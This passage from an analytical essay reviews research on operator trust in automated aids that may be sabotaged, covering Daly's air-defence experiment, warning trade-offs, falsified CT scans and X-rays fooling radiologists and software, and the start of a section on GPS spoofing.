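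The third stage sorted the words into groups. Thirty people, ten for each context, rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of the 30 words most strongly related to trust or distrust. A cluster analysis then built a tree by joining the most similar words first, then the most similar groups. The researchers cut the tree for automated systems into about a dozen groups and used these to write 12 statements. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

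| Statement about the system | Words it stands for |
|---|---|
| It is deceptive | deception, lie, falsity, betray, misleading, phony, cheat |
| It behaves in an underhanded manner | sneaky, steal |
| I am suspicious of its intent, action or outputs | mistrust, suspicion, distrust |
| I am wary of it | beware |
| Its actions will have a harmful outcome | cruel, harm |
| I am confident in it | assurance, confidence |
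| It provides security | security |
| It has integrity | honor, integrity |
| It is dependable | fidelity, loyalty |
| It is reliable | honesty, promise, reliability, trustworthy, friendship, love |
| I can trust it | entrust |
| I am familiar with it | familiarity |

The correlation of −.95 is across words, and the trust and distrust ratings came from different people. It shows that English speakers use the two terms as opposites, but an operator may still both trust and distrust the same aid.

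Two operators can get almost the same total on the form even when only one has a specific reason to check the data. An operator who knows little about her aid might mark 4 for every statement. Another, who thinks that his aid is well made but that an enemy may have reached its data, might mark 6 for all seven favourable statements and all five unfavourable ones. The researcher reverses the unfavourable answers before adding up the total, so a 6 counts as 2. The first operator scores 12 × 4 = 48 and the second 7 × 6 + 5 × 2 = 52, out of a possible 84.

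Some of the statements are also questionable. The reliability statement represents a group of words that included "friendship" and "love", and the grouping came from ten people who had no particular machine in mind. The familiarity statement may not belong in the total score, since an operator can be very familiar with a system she knows is compromised. The form also begins with five unfavourable statements, and reading about deception and harm first may influence later answers. A researcher could test for this by shuffling the statements.

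Jian and colleagues called their scale a proposal that needed validation. They suggested testing it by letting a system's performance deteriorate and checking whether people's ratings and their use of the system fell together.

### The stated cause of a failure

Bisantz and Seong used the scale in an experiment on whether the cause of a failure changes how people treat a system. Daly (2002) summarises the Buffalo group's work in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, a master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology. The experimenters attributed failures to sabotage or to faulty hardware or software, or gave no cause. They measured how well participants made decisions and which information participants selected, and took the selection as a sign of trust.

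Daly reports that the cause of a fault may affect trust and use, and that the scale could detect differences in trust as conditions changed. The abstract of *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) reports only "some support" for the factors in the researchers' theoretical framework. Neither statement gives the size or direction of the effect, so neither is evidence that sabotage lowers trust more than an accidental fault such as a broken cable.

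Operators have good reason to be more cautious with an aid that may be sabotaged than with one that has an ordinary fault, even if both have the same error rate. Suppose that two aids have each been wrong in 10 of their last 100 answers. One has a sensor that fails in the rain, so its operator can rely on it in dry weather. The other has an intruder in its data link who chooses when to interfere, so its operator will find it hard to predict from past errors which answer will be wrong next.

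### An announced attack on an air-defence aid

Daly's own experiment examined what operators do after hearing of an attack. He had 40 people act as weapons directors, who work aboard a radar aircraft and direct fighters against approaching threats. They were Air Force officers in graduate school and students in an officer-training programme, and none had done the job before. Software recommended where to send their aircraft. Directing an aircraft by hand took at least three mouse clicks and careful positioning, while accepting a recommendation took one click. A menu command accepted all current recommendations at once.

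After two 15-minute practice sessions, participants filled in a trust questionnaire and read a briefing for a fictional mission near Malta. In half of the briefings, Daly wrote that all systems were running. In the other half, he wrote that hackers had attacked the system, apparently targeting the calculations behind the recommendations, and that tests had found the recommendations about 15% less effective and reliable. He also gave half of the participants with each briefing a heavier workload, with about 2.5 times as many friendly and enemy forces to manage, which made four groups of ten people.

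Daly wanted to alter the information during the game, but his computers were not powerful enough, so no attack took place. He therefore measured how a warning affected people's use of an intact aid. In the table, trust runs from 1 to 6.

| Briefing | Workload | Trust before briefing | Trust after game | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems running | Low | 4.99 | 4.72 | 82% |
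| Systems running | High | 5.00 | 4.90 | 84% |
| Attack reported | Low | 5.29 | 3.54 | 42% |
| Attack reported | High | 4.93 | 3.38 | 62% |

The warned participants lost much of their trust in the aid but still accepted roughly half of its recommendations. Their reliance fell by far more than the 15% in the briefing might suggest. If people who normally accepted 82% had been able to identify and refuse only the damaged recommendations, they would have accepted about 70% (0.82 × 0.85). They could not tell which ones were damaged, so they also refused many sound ones.

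Those refusals were disuse only if the participants did worse by hand than with the aid. An operator who believes that 15% of recommendations are bad should still accept them if her own decisions would be bad more often. Daly analysed how often people accepted recommendations but did not compare their scores with and without them.

Workload affected participants' reliance on the aid but not their trust in it. Warned participants with the heavier workload accepted 20 percentage points more of the aid's recommendations than other warned participants did. Among unwarned participants, the difference was only two points. Daly concludes that workload weakens the link between trust and reliance, because busy people use an aid even when they doubt it.

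Daly's evidence for this is weaker than his conclusion implies. He compared the groups in pairs and found that workload made a significant difference in the warned groups but not in the others. A direct test would compare how much the warning reduced reliance under each workload. The warning reduced acceptance by 40.6 points under the low workload and by 22.4 under the high one, a difference of 18.2 points. Daly's group averages and pooled error give t = 1.98 for this difference, just short of the 2.03 needed for significance at the 5% level. The effect may well be real, but groups of ten are too small to establish it.

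Daly worries that busy operators will overuse a compromised aid, though relying on it more under a heavy workload may also be sensible. Suppose an operator working by hand makes a good decision 90% of the time but can direct only ten aircraft in the time available, and 85% of the aid's recommendations are good. With eight aircraft, she does slightly better by hand, averaging 7.2 good decisions compared with 6.8 using the aid. With 20 aircraft, she should direct ten by hand and accept recommendations for the other ten, which would otherwise have no orders. This gives an average of 9 + 8.5 = 17.5 good decisions. She should now accept half of the aid's recommendations instead of none, although her trust in it has not changed.

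That calculation assumes that the bad recommendations are spread evenly. An adversary might corrupt only the recommendation that protects the most important target. A busy operator who accepts the whole list with one menu command would accept that recommendation too, and the 19 sound decisions might not make up for the loss.

The briefing also mentioned both an attack and a drop in reliability, so participants may have reacted to the hackers or only to the figure of 15%. A third briefing that attributed the same drop to a hardware fault would have separated the two effects, much as the Buffalo experiment separated the causes of failure. Some participants may also have guessed how the experimenter expected them to behave after reading about sabotage.

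Daly reports a correlation of .68 between trust after the game and the share of recommendations accepted. This is not strong evidence that trust drives reliance, because the warning lowered both, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other. His questionnaire, which came from the University of South Florida, also included three statements about the respondent's willingness to accept the aid's recommendations in risky, safe and uncertain situations. People who had just spent a game refusing recommendations could answer by describing what they had done, so part of the correlation may be between behaviour and a report of that behaviour.

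An earlier thesis by Fields, which Daly reviews, found no effect of a perceived attack on people's reliance in a similar simulation. Participants could contact someone to verify suspect information, but some said they were too busy or forgot that they could. The results may differ from Daly's because the warnings were worded differently. Daly named the damaged function and gave a figure for the damage, and afterwards all 20 warned participants confirmed that the scenario had indicated an attack.

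People do not always overrule an aid, even when they can see evidence that it is wrong. Daly cites an experiment by Conejo and Wickens in which an aid directed pilots' attention to targets on the ground. The aid occasionally pointed to the wrong object, and the pilots were still very likely to choose that object, although they knew what the true target was and could see it on the display.

Biros, Daly and Gunsch returned to the subject in a 2004 paper on task load, trust in automation and the detection of deception. Later researchers cite it for the finding that participants with a higher workload relied more on automation. Daly's thesis could provide no evidence on the detection of deception because its participants received no false recommendations.

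### Conflicting advice from a person and a map

A warned operator who stops relying on an aid needs another source of advice, often another person. In 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo plane were on course to collide, and their automated systems told one crew to descend and the other to climb. The first crew descended, but the second followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend as well, and the planes collided. *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids* (Pearson, Welk and colleagues, 2016) uses this accident to introduce an experiment in which human and automated advice conflict.

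In one experiment, 126 undergraduates were asked to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A computer map showed past bomb sites and enemy territory, and one route had the fewest dangers nearby. In a video about 30 seconds long, an intelligence officer recommended a different route based on separate information. Some participants saw the map first, some saw the officer first, and others saw both together. After choosing, they rated their trust in each source, their workload and the risk. The questions about the map came from the version of the trust scale that Bisantz and Seong had used.

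People who felt that the task was riskier trusted the officer somewhat more, and people who reported a higher workload trusted the map somewhat less. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk went with an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in trust in the officer, and the same increase in reported workload went with a decrease of 0.23 in trust in the map. A person's general tendency to trust others predicted both kinds of trust better, with coefficients of 0.50 for the officer and 0.34 for the map. Slightly more people followed the officer when choosing a route, but the difference was not statistically significant.

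Pearson and colleagues asked people how much risk and workload they had felt, rather than varying either one. Some participants may have worked harder because they found the map unconvincing, in which case distrust caused the workload. The workload questions were also a poor measure because answers to them agreed poorly with one another (a reliability coefficient of .49, compared with .87 or more for the trust scales). One was about physical effort, which had little meaning for people clicking on a screen.

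Together, the two studies suggest that the effect of workload depends on whether it is easier to follow the aid or to ignore it. Daly's busy participants relied more on their aid, and accepting its recommendations saved them work. Pearson's busy students trusted their map less, and it saved them no work because they still had to read the danger signs and weigh them against what the officer had said. Pearson and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that checking whether a tool deserves trust is itself work and a busy person may not think it worthwhile.

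An earlier experiment by Lyons and Stokes, using a version of the same task, found the opposite pattern for risk, with people relying more on automation when the danger was greater. It had 40 participants, and Pearson and colleagues doubt that its human adviser was equally consistent throughout. They also point out that Lyons and Stokes measured reliance, whereas their own study found effects only on trust. The evidence is too mixed to predict whether an operator in danger will turn to a colleague or a machine.

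Nobody told the students that either source might be compromised. They received no evidence about which one was right, so there was no correct level of trust. An operator under attack is often in a similar position when two sources first disagree, but can usually seek more evidence before acting.

### Suspicion

An operator who distrusts an aid has decided that it will not help, while a suspicious operator thinks that someone may be interfering with it and wants to find out. The total score on the Buffalo questionnaire does not distinguish distrust from suspicion, because the statement about suspicion is one of the five unfavourable ones and is scored in the same way as those about deception and harm. The difference matters during an attack because a suspicious operator has much more reason to examine the aid.

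The driver with the navigation app illustrates the difference. Her app was right 95% of the time when intact and 20% when compromised, and she was right 80% of the time alone. Suppose now that she can make a check that reveals for certain which state the app is in. Write p for the chance of compromise. After the check, she follows an intact app and ignores a compromised one, so her expected accuracy is

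0.95 × (1 − p) + 0.80 × p = 0.95 − 0.15p.

Without the check, she gets 0.95 − 0.75p by following the app or 0.80 by ignoring it, whichever is higher. The value of the check is how much more she gets with it.

| Chance of compromise | Best accuracy without check | Accuracy with check | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93.5% | 94.7% | 1.2 |
| 20% | 80.0% | 92.0% | 12.0 |
| 64% | 80.0% | 85.4% | 5.4 |
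| 95% | 80.0% | 80.75% | 0.75 |

Checking is most useful at 20%, where following and ignoring the app are equally good, and has very little use for someone who is almost sure either way. Warnings that push people straight from trust to distrust therefore make them skip the range in which checking would help most. Daly's participants had no way to check, so they could only accept recommendations or work by hand.

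The US Air Force later paid for research on suspicion itself. AFOSR, its office for basic research, wrote that operators can err by failing to report an attack, which lets the intruder continue, or by reporting every harmless fault, which wastes the time of the specialists who must investigate. It complained that defenders had concentrated on technology and largely ignored the operator. For example, it noted that a pop-up message about a possible intrusion works only if operators notice it, which depends on how much they trust the warning system.

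*BRI* (Santos, 2017), the final report of a project that AFOSR funded between 2012 and 2014, treats trust, distrust and suspicion as three distinct states. The project's teams surveyed people about how cyber attacks affect operators and ran an experiment in a simulated control environment. They tried to recognise suspicion from typing rhythms, mouse movements and webcam images, and one researcher hypothesised that a set of bodily signs might distinguish the three states. However, a change in typing rhythm could come from fatigue or a harder task as easily as from suspicion.

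A reliable sign of suspicion would let a defender offer help when an operator began to doubt the screen. An attacker who could detect the same sign might stop interfering until her suspicion had passed. AFOSR wanted to know how to aim cyber operations at particular people and times, and one part of the project dealt with ways of manipulating an operator's suspicion.

### What a warning gains and what it costs

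*Inside the Fence* (Biros, George and Zmud, 2008) reports a field experiment on whether warnings and training help people detect planted false data. The participants were professionals who used computer data in their work. Traditional classroom training had no effect on detection. People warned that the data might be poor found more of the errors. Those who also received training just before the task found still more, but they also raised more false alarms. Even the best detectors found only 25% of the manipulated data.

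The failure of classroom training is discouraging for armed forces, which use it to prepare people for most dangers. The Air Force Institute of Technology was particularly interested in the question. In *The Effect of Contextual-Based Training on Artifact-Based Deception Detection*, Autrey (2001) studied how context-based training affects people's ability to detect deceptive artifacts. Biros chaired her thesis committee, as he did Daly's. *Task performance under deceptive conditions*, by Biros, Hass and colleagues, studied warnings in group work, with 108 people in teams of three whose members had similar instructions but different goals. The possible deceiver was a teammate, which is a different problem from a corrupted database because a teammate can answer questions.

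More detections accompanied by more false alarms can mean two things. People may have become better at telling false data from true, or simply readier to call anything false. The sensitivity measure d′ from signal detection theory separates the two. Suppose that before a warning, people identify 10% of falsified reports and wrongly reject 1% of sound ones. After it, they identify 25% and wrongly reject 5%. These figures are invented, apart from the 25%, which is the best performance that Biros and colleagues observed. They give

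- before the warning: d′ = z(0.10) − z(0.01) = −1.28 + 2.33, or about 1.04
- after the warning: d′ = z(0.25) − z(0.05) = −0.67 + 1.64, or about 0.97

After the warning, the people in this example detect false reports more than twice as often, but they are no better at telling false reports from true ones. They only require less evidence before calling a report false. A study that reported only detection rates would make the warning look effective.

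Lowering that threshold can still be worthwhile if falsified reports are common or harmful enough. Among 1,000 reports of which 20 are false, the warning would raise the number of falsifications people catch from two to five, and the number of sound reports they reject from about 10 to 49. That is 39 more false alarms for three more catches, so the warning is worthwhile only if a missed falsification does at least 13 times as much harm as a false alarm.

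In general, let π be the share of reports that are false, and let ΔH and ΔF be the increases in the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The warning pays if

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > ((1 − π) / π) × (ΔF / ΔH).

If investigators have found a break-in and think that 30% of the reports are false, the right-hand side falls to (0.70 / 0.30) × (0.04 / 0.15), or about 0.62, so the warning is worthwhile even if a miss does somewhat less harm than a false alarm. This supports the recommendation of Biros and colleagues to sensitise staff when an incident is suspected. A permanent warning does the same harm on every day without an incident, and staff may learn to ignore it. The same calculation applies when hospitals consider warning radiologists about falsified scans.

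A false alarm about sabotage takes time to investigate, and it also deprives the operator of sound advice for as long as she avoids the aid. In the low-workload half of Daly's experiment, the warning led people to refuse 40 more recommendations in every hundred. The experiment included no real attack, so it cannot show whether the benefit of refusing corrupted advice would outweigh the loss of sound advice. To find out, researchers would have to vary the warning and the corruption separately, giving operators either a compromised or an intact aid, with or without a warning.

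Daly also concludes that an attacker could lower an opponent's trust in its own systems and slow its decisions by making it believe it had been attacked, whether or not it had. His experiment supports the claim about trust. A written briefing was enough to make people trust and use an aid less, even though nobody had tampered with it. He did not report how long their decisions took. Participants had no reason to doubt the source of the briefing, however, and a rumour from the enemy would be less believable. An adversary might do better to leave traces of a minor break-in for the defenders to find, so that the operators' own side warns them.

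## Falsified medical scans read by radiologists and software

Many radiologists read scans with the help of a program that marks suspicious spots or estimates the risk of disease. The program can point out a tumour that the radiologist missed, and the radiologist can overrule the program when it is wrong. This works only if the two seldom make the same mistake, yet both depend on the same image, which they retrieve from a central archive in a typical hospital. An adversary who alters the image between the scanner and the archive corrupts the evidence for both without having to tamper with the program.

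### Tumours added to and removed from lung scans

Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, tested an attack that falsifies CT scans, which are three-dimensional images built from many X-ray slices. They trained one neural network to draw lung nodules (small lumps that can be cancerous) that fit the surrounding tissue, and another to replace real nodules with healthy-looking tissue. With a hospital's permission, they also showed that an outsider could intercept scans on its internal network.

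Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 lung scans, 70 of them falsified, and spent about ten minutes on each scan. They read the first 80 without knowing about the tampering. Of these, 30 had cancer added, 30 had cancer removed, ten were of patients who really had cancer and ten were of healthy patients. The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them the last 20 scans, five of each kind, to identify real nodules, fake nodules and places where nodules had been removed.

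| Alteration | Radiologists deceived before they knew | Radiologists deceived after they knew |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed | 94% | 87% |

In the first 80 scans, the radiologists found cancer in 29 of 30 readings of patients who had it and made no errors on the healthy patients whose scans were genuine. They thought that all the patients with added tumours needed follow-up and that a third of them needed a biopsy or surgery immediately. More experienced radiologists considered the false tumours more dangerous. Only one radiologist reported anything odd, some visual noise near where a nodule had been removed from a scan.

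Some of these figures are inconsistent or based on few readings. Mirsky and colleagues' table of individual results shows that the radiologists declared patients with removed cancer healthy in 81 of 90 readings, or 90% rather than 94%. The warned radiologists gave only 15 readings of each kind, so 60% and 87% correspond to 9 and 13 readings. The paper also gives rates of 70% and 90% after the warning, which fit the same results if the screening program is counted as a fourth reader that the attack always deceived.

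Knowing about the attack helped radiologists detect added tumours much more than removed ones. They could examine an added tumour, and one radiologist noticed a pattern that gave several away, but a removed tumour leaves only ordinary-looking tissue. The warned radiologists recognised the removal in 2 of 30 judgments (7%) about places where the researchers had removed a nodule, and wrongly reported one in 5 of 23 judgments (22%) about untouched places. For removals, the warning therefore produced mostly false alarms.

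The warned radiologists also had little confidence in their judgments. Mirsky and colleagues suspect that a radiologist who expects to be wrong may decide not to report a suspicion. The attack would then continue even though somebody had noticed it.

Cruder forgeries were easier to catch. When the researchers pasted ready-made images of tumours into ten scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. Reading the 20 scans took about two hours, longer than a busy department could spend on 20 patients.

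### Why the software gave no second opinion

The program that read the first 80 scans had won a million-dollar competition for lung-cancer screening in 2017. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours. Mirsky and colleagues' table shows that the program still found cancer in four of the 30 scans from which they had removed it, although they write that the attack deceived the program completely. The program's error rate on those 30 scans was 87%, about the same as the radiologists'.

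The program was intact throughout, and both it and the radiologists did what they had been trained to do. A recent review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, distinguishes between a program misreading a real image and the image itself being fake. A radiologist can correct a misreading by looking at the image, but a radiologist who looks at a fake image only repeats the program's mistake. This is the kind of common-mode failure that Llinas and colleagues' model predicts when several sensors share one false terrain record.

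A small calculation shows how much protection is lost. Suppose that a radiologist and a program each err on 10% of scans. If their errors are independent, both are wrong about the same scan with probability

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01,

or 1% of the time. Now suppose that 5% of scans are false and always deceive both readers. For each reader's overall error rate to remain 10%, each must err on 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3%, of the genuine scans. If those errors are independent, both readers are wrong with probability

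0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053.

Each reader is as accurate as before, but the two are now both wrong about the same scan five times as often. If c is the share of falsified scans and e is each reader's error rate on genuine ones, the probability that both are wrong is c + (1 − c) × e².

| False scans | Each reader's errors on genuine scans | Each reader's errors overall | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
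| 0% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 8.2% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

A hospital that measured only each reader's accuracy could not distinguish these four situations. Even the 1% figure is optimistic, because faint nodules are hard for both people and programs, so the two share some errors on genuine scans.

Agreement between the radiologist and the program also becomes misleading. Suppose both report cancer. On genuine scans, the program reports cancer in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, so its agreement multiplies the odds of real cancer against an honest mistake by the radiologist by nine. But the program would also report cancer in nearly every scan with an added tumour, so its agreement does nothing to rule out tampering.

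Mirsky and colleagues measured agreement among the three radiologists and the program with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when readers agree no more than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.84, which researchers usually regard as excellent. Mirsky and colleagues inferred that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results. Such high agreement also means that a hospital could grow more certain of a false diagnosis with each additional opinion.

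Hospitals already face an accidental version of this problem. Staff sometimes file an X-ray under the wrong patient's name, and everyone who opens the file reads the wrong person's image. *Patient Re-Identification Based on Deep Metric Learning in Trunk Computed Tomography Images*, a study of software that checks whose body a scan shows, cites a rate of 0.075% at one hospital. If every such mix-up misled two readers, and each independently erred on 10% of correctly filed images, both would be wrong on 1.07% of images, compared with 1% without the mix-ups. A second reader would still help a lot on average, but an adversary chooses which patient to target, and a second reader may give that patient almost no extra protection.

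### Mammograms altered to deceive a program and a person

Some attacks leave the person with better information than the program. An adversary can add noise to an image that is too faint for people to see but makes a program misclassify it. The tumour, or its absence, remains as visible as before. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) point out in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a specialist may easily catch this, because the program's answer doesn't match the image. The program's errors and the radiologist's then have separate causes, so the calculation that assumes independent readers is closer to the truth. To catch the program's error, the radiologist must still look at the image and trust her own reading, which people who see an aid's answer first may fail to do.

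Their own experiment tested a harder attack, which changed the visible signs of disease to deceive both a program and a person. They used 4,346 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) from 1,284 women and trained a program to recognise cancer. Other neural networks then inserted cancerous tissue into healthy images and removed it from images of cancer.

The program was only moderately accurate on the real images, correctly classifying 44 of 74 images of cancer and 319 of 364 healthy ones. After the alterations, it changed its answer on 42 of those 44 images and 209 of those 319, a total of 251 of 363, or 69%. It also separated the falsified "cancers" from the falsified "healthy" images better than it separated the real ones. The chance that it gave a random cancer image a higher score than a random healthy image was 82% for real images and 94% for falsified ones. The falsified images apparently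 showed clearer signs of disease and health than the real ones did.

Five breast radiologists then looked at a mixture of real and altered images and judged whether each was real. After studying 100 real images alongside their altered versions, they repeated the task with new images. The table shows their results for the higher of the two image resolutions.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes recognised, before and after training | Real images accepted, before and after training |
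|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped the more experienced radiologists with little or no downside, but the table clearly supports this for only one of them, the radiologist with 12 years of experience. The one with 13 years recognised more fakes only because she called more images fake. Her sensitivity (d′) was 0.41 before the training and 0.36 after. Warnings about sabotage can have the same effect. The least experienced radiologist became worse at recognising fakes after the training. Spending longer didn't help either, since the two slowest readers were also the least accurate.

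The radiologists did not diagnose the patients, so the study cannot show how often a radiologist and the program would both have been wrong about the same woman, as in a common-mode failure. In the 112 images where the program's diagnosis stayed correct, it might have alerted a radiologist whom the alteration had deceived. Disagreement between the program and the radiologist can be useful even if the program cannot recognise tampering, provided it leads somebody to check.

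### Recognising synthetic X-rays

Falsifying a scan in 2019 required training a special network, but by 2026 people could produce plausible X-rays by describing them to a general-purpose AI system. In March 2026, a team led by Mickael Tordjman at Mount Sinai in New York published an experiment on whether radiologists notice such fakes. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), 17 radiologists from six countries examined two sets of X-rays totaling 264 images, half of them synthetic. ChatGPT generated the fakes in the first set, and RoentGen, a chest X-ray generator built by Stanford researchers, produced those in the second.

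The radiologists first rated the technical quality of the images in the ChatGPT set without knowing the purpose of the study. When the researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) recognised that some images were synthetic, according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a commentary for doctors on fake images, mistakenly reports the 41% as a share of images rather than of radiologists.

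Once they knew fakes were present, the radiologists judged 75% of the ChatGPT set and 70% of the RoentGen set correctly. Guessing would have given about 50%. Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. Specialists in bones and muscles did better than others, but years of experience made no difference. Tordjman said the fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, straight spines and symmetrical lungs. Images from later generators may not have these flaws.

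Experience probably didn't help because diagnosing an image and telling whether it is real are different skills. *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary in the urgent care journal JUCM, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic images, so an easy diagnosis was no sign that an image was real.

The researchers also asked four AI models whether each image was real. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. GPT-4o missed some of the fakes even though it had generated them. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores may be a poor guide to how newer models would perform.

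Newer image generators have made the radiologists' task harder. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) reports an experiment with two of them, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Four radiologists looked at 320 real chest X-rays showing disease and 1,280 synthetic ones. They recognised 45% of the fakes and accepted 92% of the real images as real. They recognised 56% of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34% of those made by adding disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person.

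Experiments that alter real X-rays are a better guide to an attack on a hospital than those that generate entirely synthetic images, because the adversary would usually alter a patient's existing image. The altered image keeps the patient's own anatomy. The ribs and heart in an entirely synthetic image would not match the patient's, and Zhou and colleagues note that a radiologist could discover this from earlier images and the patient's history.

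The experiment probably misstates how well radiologists detect fakes, in ways that are hard to predict, because 80% of its images were fake and the radiologists did not know the proportion. It also doesn't show how useful their suspicions would be in practice, where fakes must be very rare. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 chest X-rays and ten are fake. If radiologists recognise 45% of fakes and wrongly suspect 7.6% of real images, they will catch four or five fakes and raise about 760 false alarms. Fewer than one suspicion in 150 would be correct. As with warnings about sabotage, asking radiologists to look for fakes makes more sense just after a break-in than all the time.

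More readers could help in this task, at a price. The radiologists in Wang and colleagues' experiment seldom agreed about which images were fake (kappa was 0.13 for those based on a real X-ray). If four people each recognise 34% of such fakes and their misses are independent, the chance that at least one of them recognises a given fake is

1 − 0.66⁴ ≈ 0.81.

But the chance that at least one of the radiologists suspects a given real image also rises, from 7.6% to about 27%. The low agreement suggests that they noticed different clues or were often guessing, but the data are not enough to determine which.

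Comparison with a real image was more promising. Wang and colleagues showed each radiologist the fakes they had missed, next to real X-rays of the same disease. The radiologists then identified the fake 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 34%, because the radiologists knew that one image in each pair was fake and could have been right 50% of the time by guessing. Hospitals rarely have a real image to compare with a suspect one.

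### Programs that look for forgeries

While a diagnostic program looks for disease, a second program could check the same image for traces of tampering. Because the two look for different things, a fake that fools one might not fool the other. Tampering detectors exist, but most of the evidence that they work comes from the teams that built them. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) argues that general tools for detecting fake photographs work poorly on medical images because they rely on features of faces and natural scenes. The study assembled fakes from 12 generators and six kinds of medical imaging to train a specialised detector.

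In *MedForge*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that add or remove signs of disease in real scans when given a written instruction. They built a collection of scans covering 19 conditions, marked the location of each alteration, and trained a detector that explains its verdict. They argue that most earlier detectors give no reasons, and that systems that explain a verdict after reaching it may invent evidence in unclear cases. A radiologist deciding whether to trust a scan needs to know where to look, but an invented reason could lead her to reject a genuine scan.

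*Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* presents a detector that could screen brain scans in the hospital's archive before radiologists see them. A detector there would miss alterations made between the archive and the radiologist's screen, because it would have examined the genuine image. The researchers also limit their findings to tumours in brain MRI, so a hospital would need to know how the detector performs on every other kind of scan it takes. An adversary with a copy of the detector could test forgeries on it until one passed. Such testing would not help against signatures that the scanner attaches to each image, because they reveal any later change, however realistic.

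### Laboratory attacks and hospital practice

None of these experiments altered a scan that doctors were using to treat a patient. Searches of the news and medical literature found no confirmed case of doctors acting on a falsified patient scan. *Medical Device Image Tampering* (2019), a briefing by the US Department of Health and Human Services, describes the work of Mirsky and colleagues as a research demonstration and mentions no clinical incident.

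The lack of known cases is some evidence that such attacks are rare. Criminals who break into hospital computer systems can already demand money by blocking access to records, which is simpler than forging a tumour. But a successful forgery would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis, and a hospital that doesn't digitally sign its images would have trouble proving otherwise. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that everyone notices.

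Fraud by patients may be a more likely use. Tordjman told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that people could use false X-rays in insurance claims and lawsuits. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could alter a normal X-ray of their own chest so that it appears to show illness. The little evidence available suggests such fraud isn't yet common. In Recently Heard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes*, a Pennsylvania hospital group and the state agency that runs public health insurance both report few attempts at fraud using any kind of AI. The article also describes one insurer that is adding a tool to look for anomalies in medical images.

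The experiments also gave radiologists less information than they have at work. In *Hospital viruses*, an April 2019 Washington Post article reposted by Ben-Gurion University, emergency physician and security researcher Christian Dameff points out that doctors normally do further tests before surgery or chemotherapy. He adds that a false diagnosis would still cause distress and insurance problems.

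Whether a further test helps depends on where its information comes from. A biopsy provides an independent check because it examines tissue from the patient's body, so a false image cannot corrupt it. A second CT scan passes through the same archive as the first, and the same intruder could alter it to show the tumour growing or shrinking.

These safeguards protect patients much better against added tumours than against removed ones. A report of cancer leads to more tests, one of which will probably contradict it. After a report of healthy lungs, the patient usually goes home without a biopsy because doctors see no nodule to test. A patient with symptoms might return, but one without symptoms, whose cancer only routine screening would have found, has no reason to. Removals were also the hardest changes for radiologists in the 2019 experiment to detect after the warning.

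An adversary could also try to undermine a hospital's trust in all its images. Nancy Boniel, one of the radiologists in the experiment, said that she felt "like the carpet was pulled out from under me" when she learned of the tampering. Mirsky and colleagues describe blackmail in which an intruder alters a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. The hospital would have to scan patients again or find copies that the intruder could not have reached, because radiologists rereading the scans would miss many of the forgeries and suspect a far larger number of genuine ones. Even an empty threat might work on a hospital that cannot prove its images are genuine.

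## False satellite positions on ships and in aircraft

A ship's electronic chart, the radio system that identifies the ship to others, and often the autopilot all take the ship's position from satellite signals. An adversary who transmits false signals can corrupt all three from outside the ship. At sea, the main danger is that a crew believes a false position. In aircraft, false positions also set off false warnings of high ground, and pilots who have heard many of them may ignore a real one.

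### How a receiver finds its position

The best-known satellite navigation system is the American GPS, and Russia, China and Europe run others. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its own place in orbit. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light, which gives about 300 metres for every millionth of a second. Its own clock is less accurate than the satellites' clocks, so every distance is wrong by the same unknown amount:

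measured distance = true distance + c × b,

where c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The receiver has to find three coordinates and b, so it needs at least four satellites. New Atlas puts the usual accuracy at about 5 metres. The calculation also yields the correct time, which other equipment on board can use.

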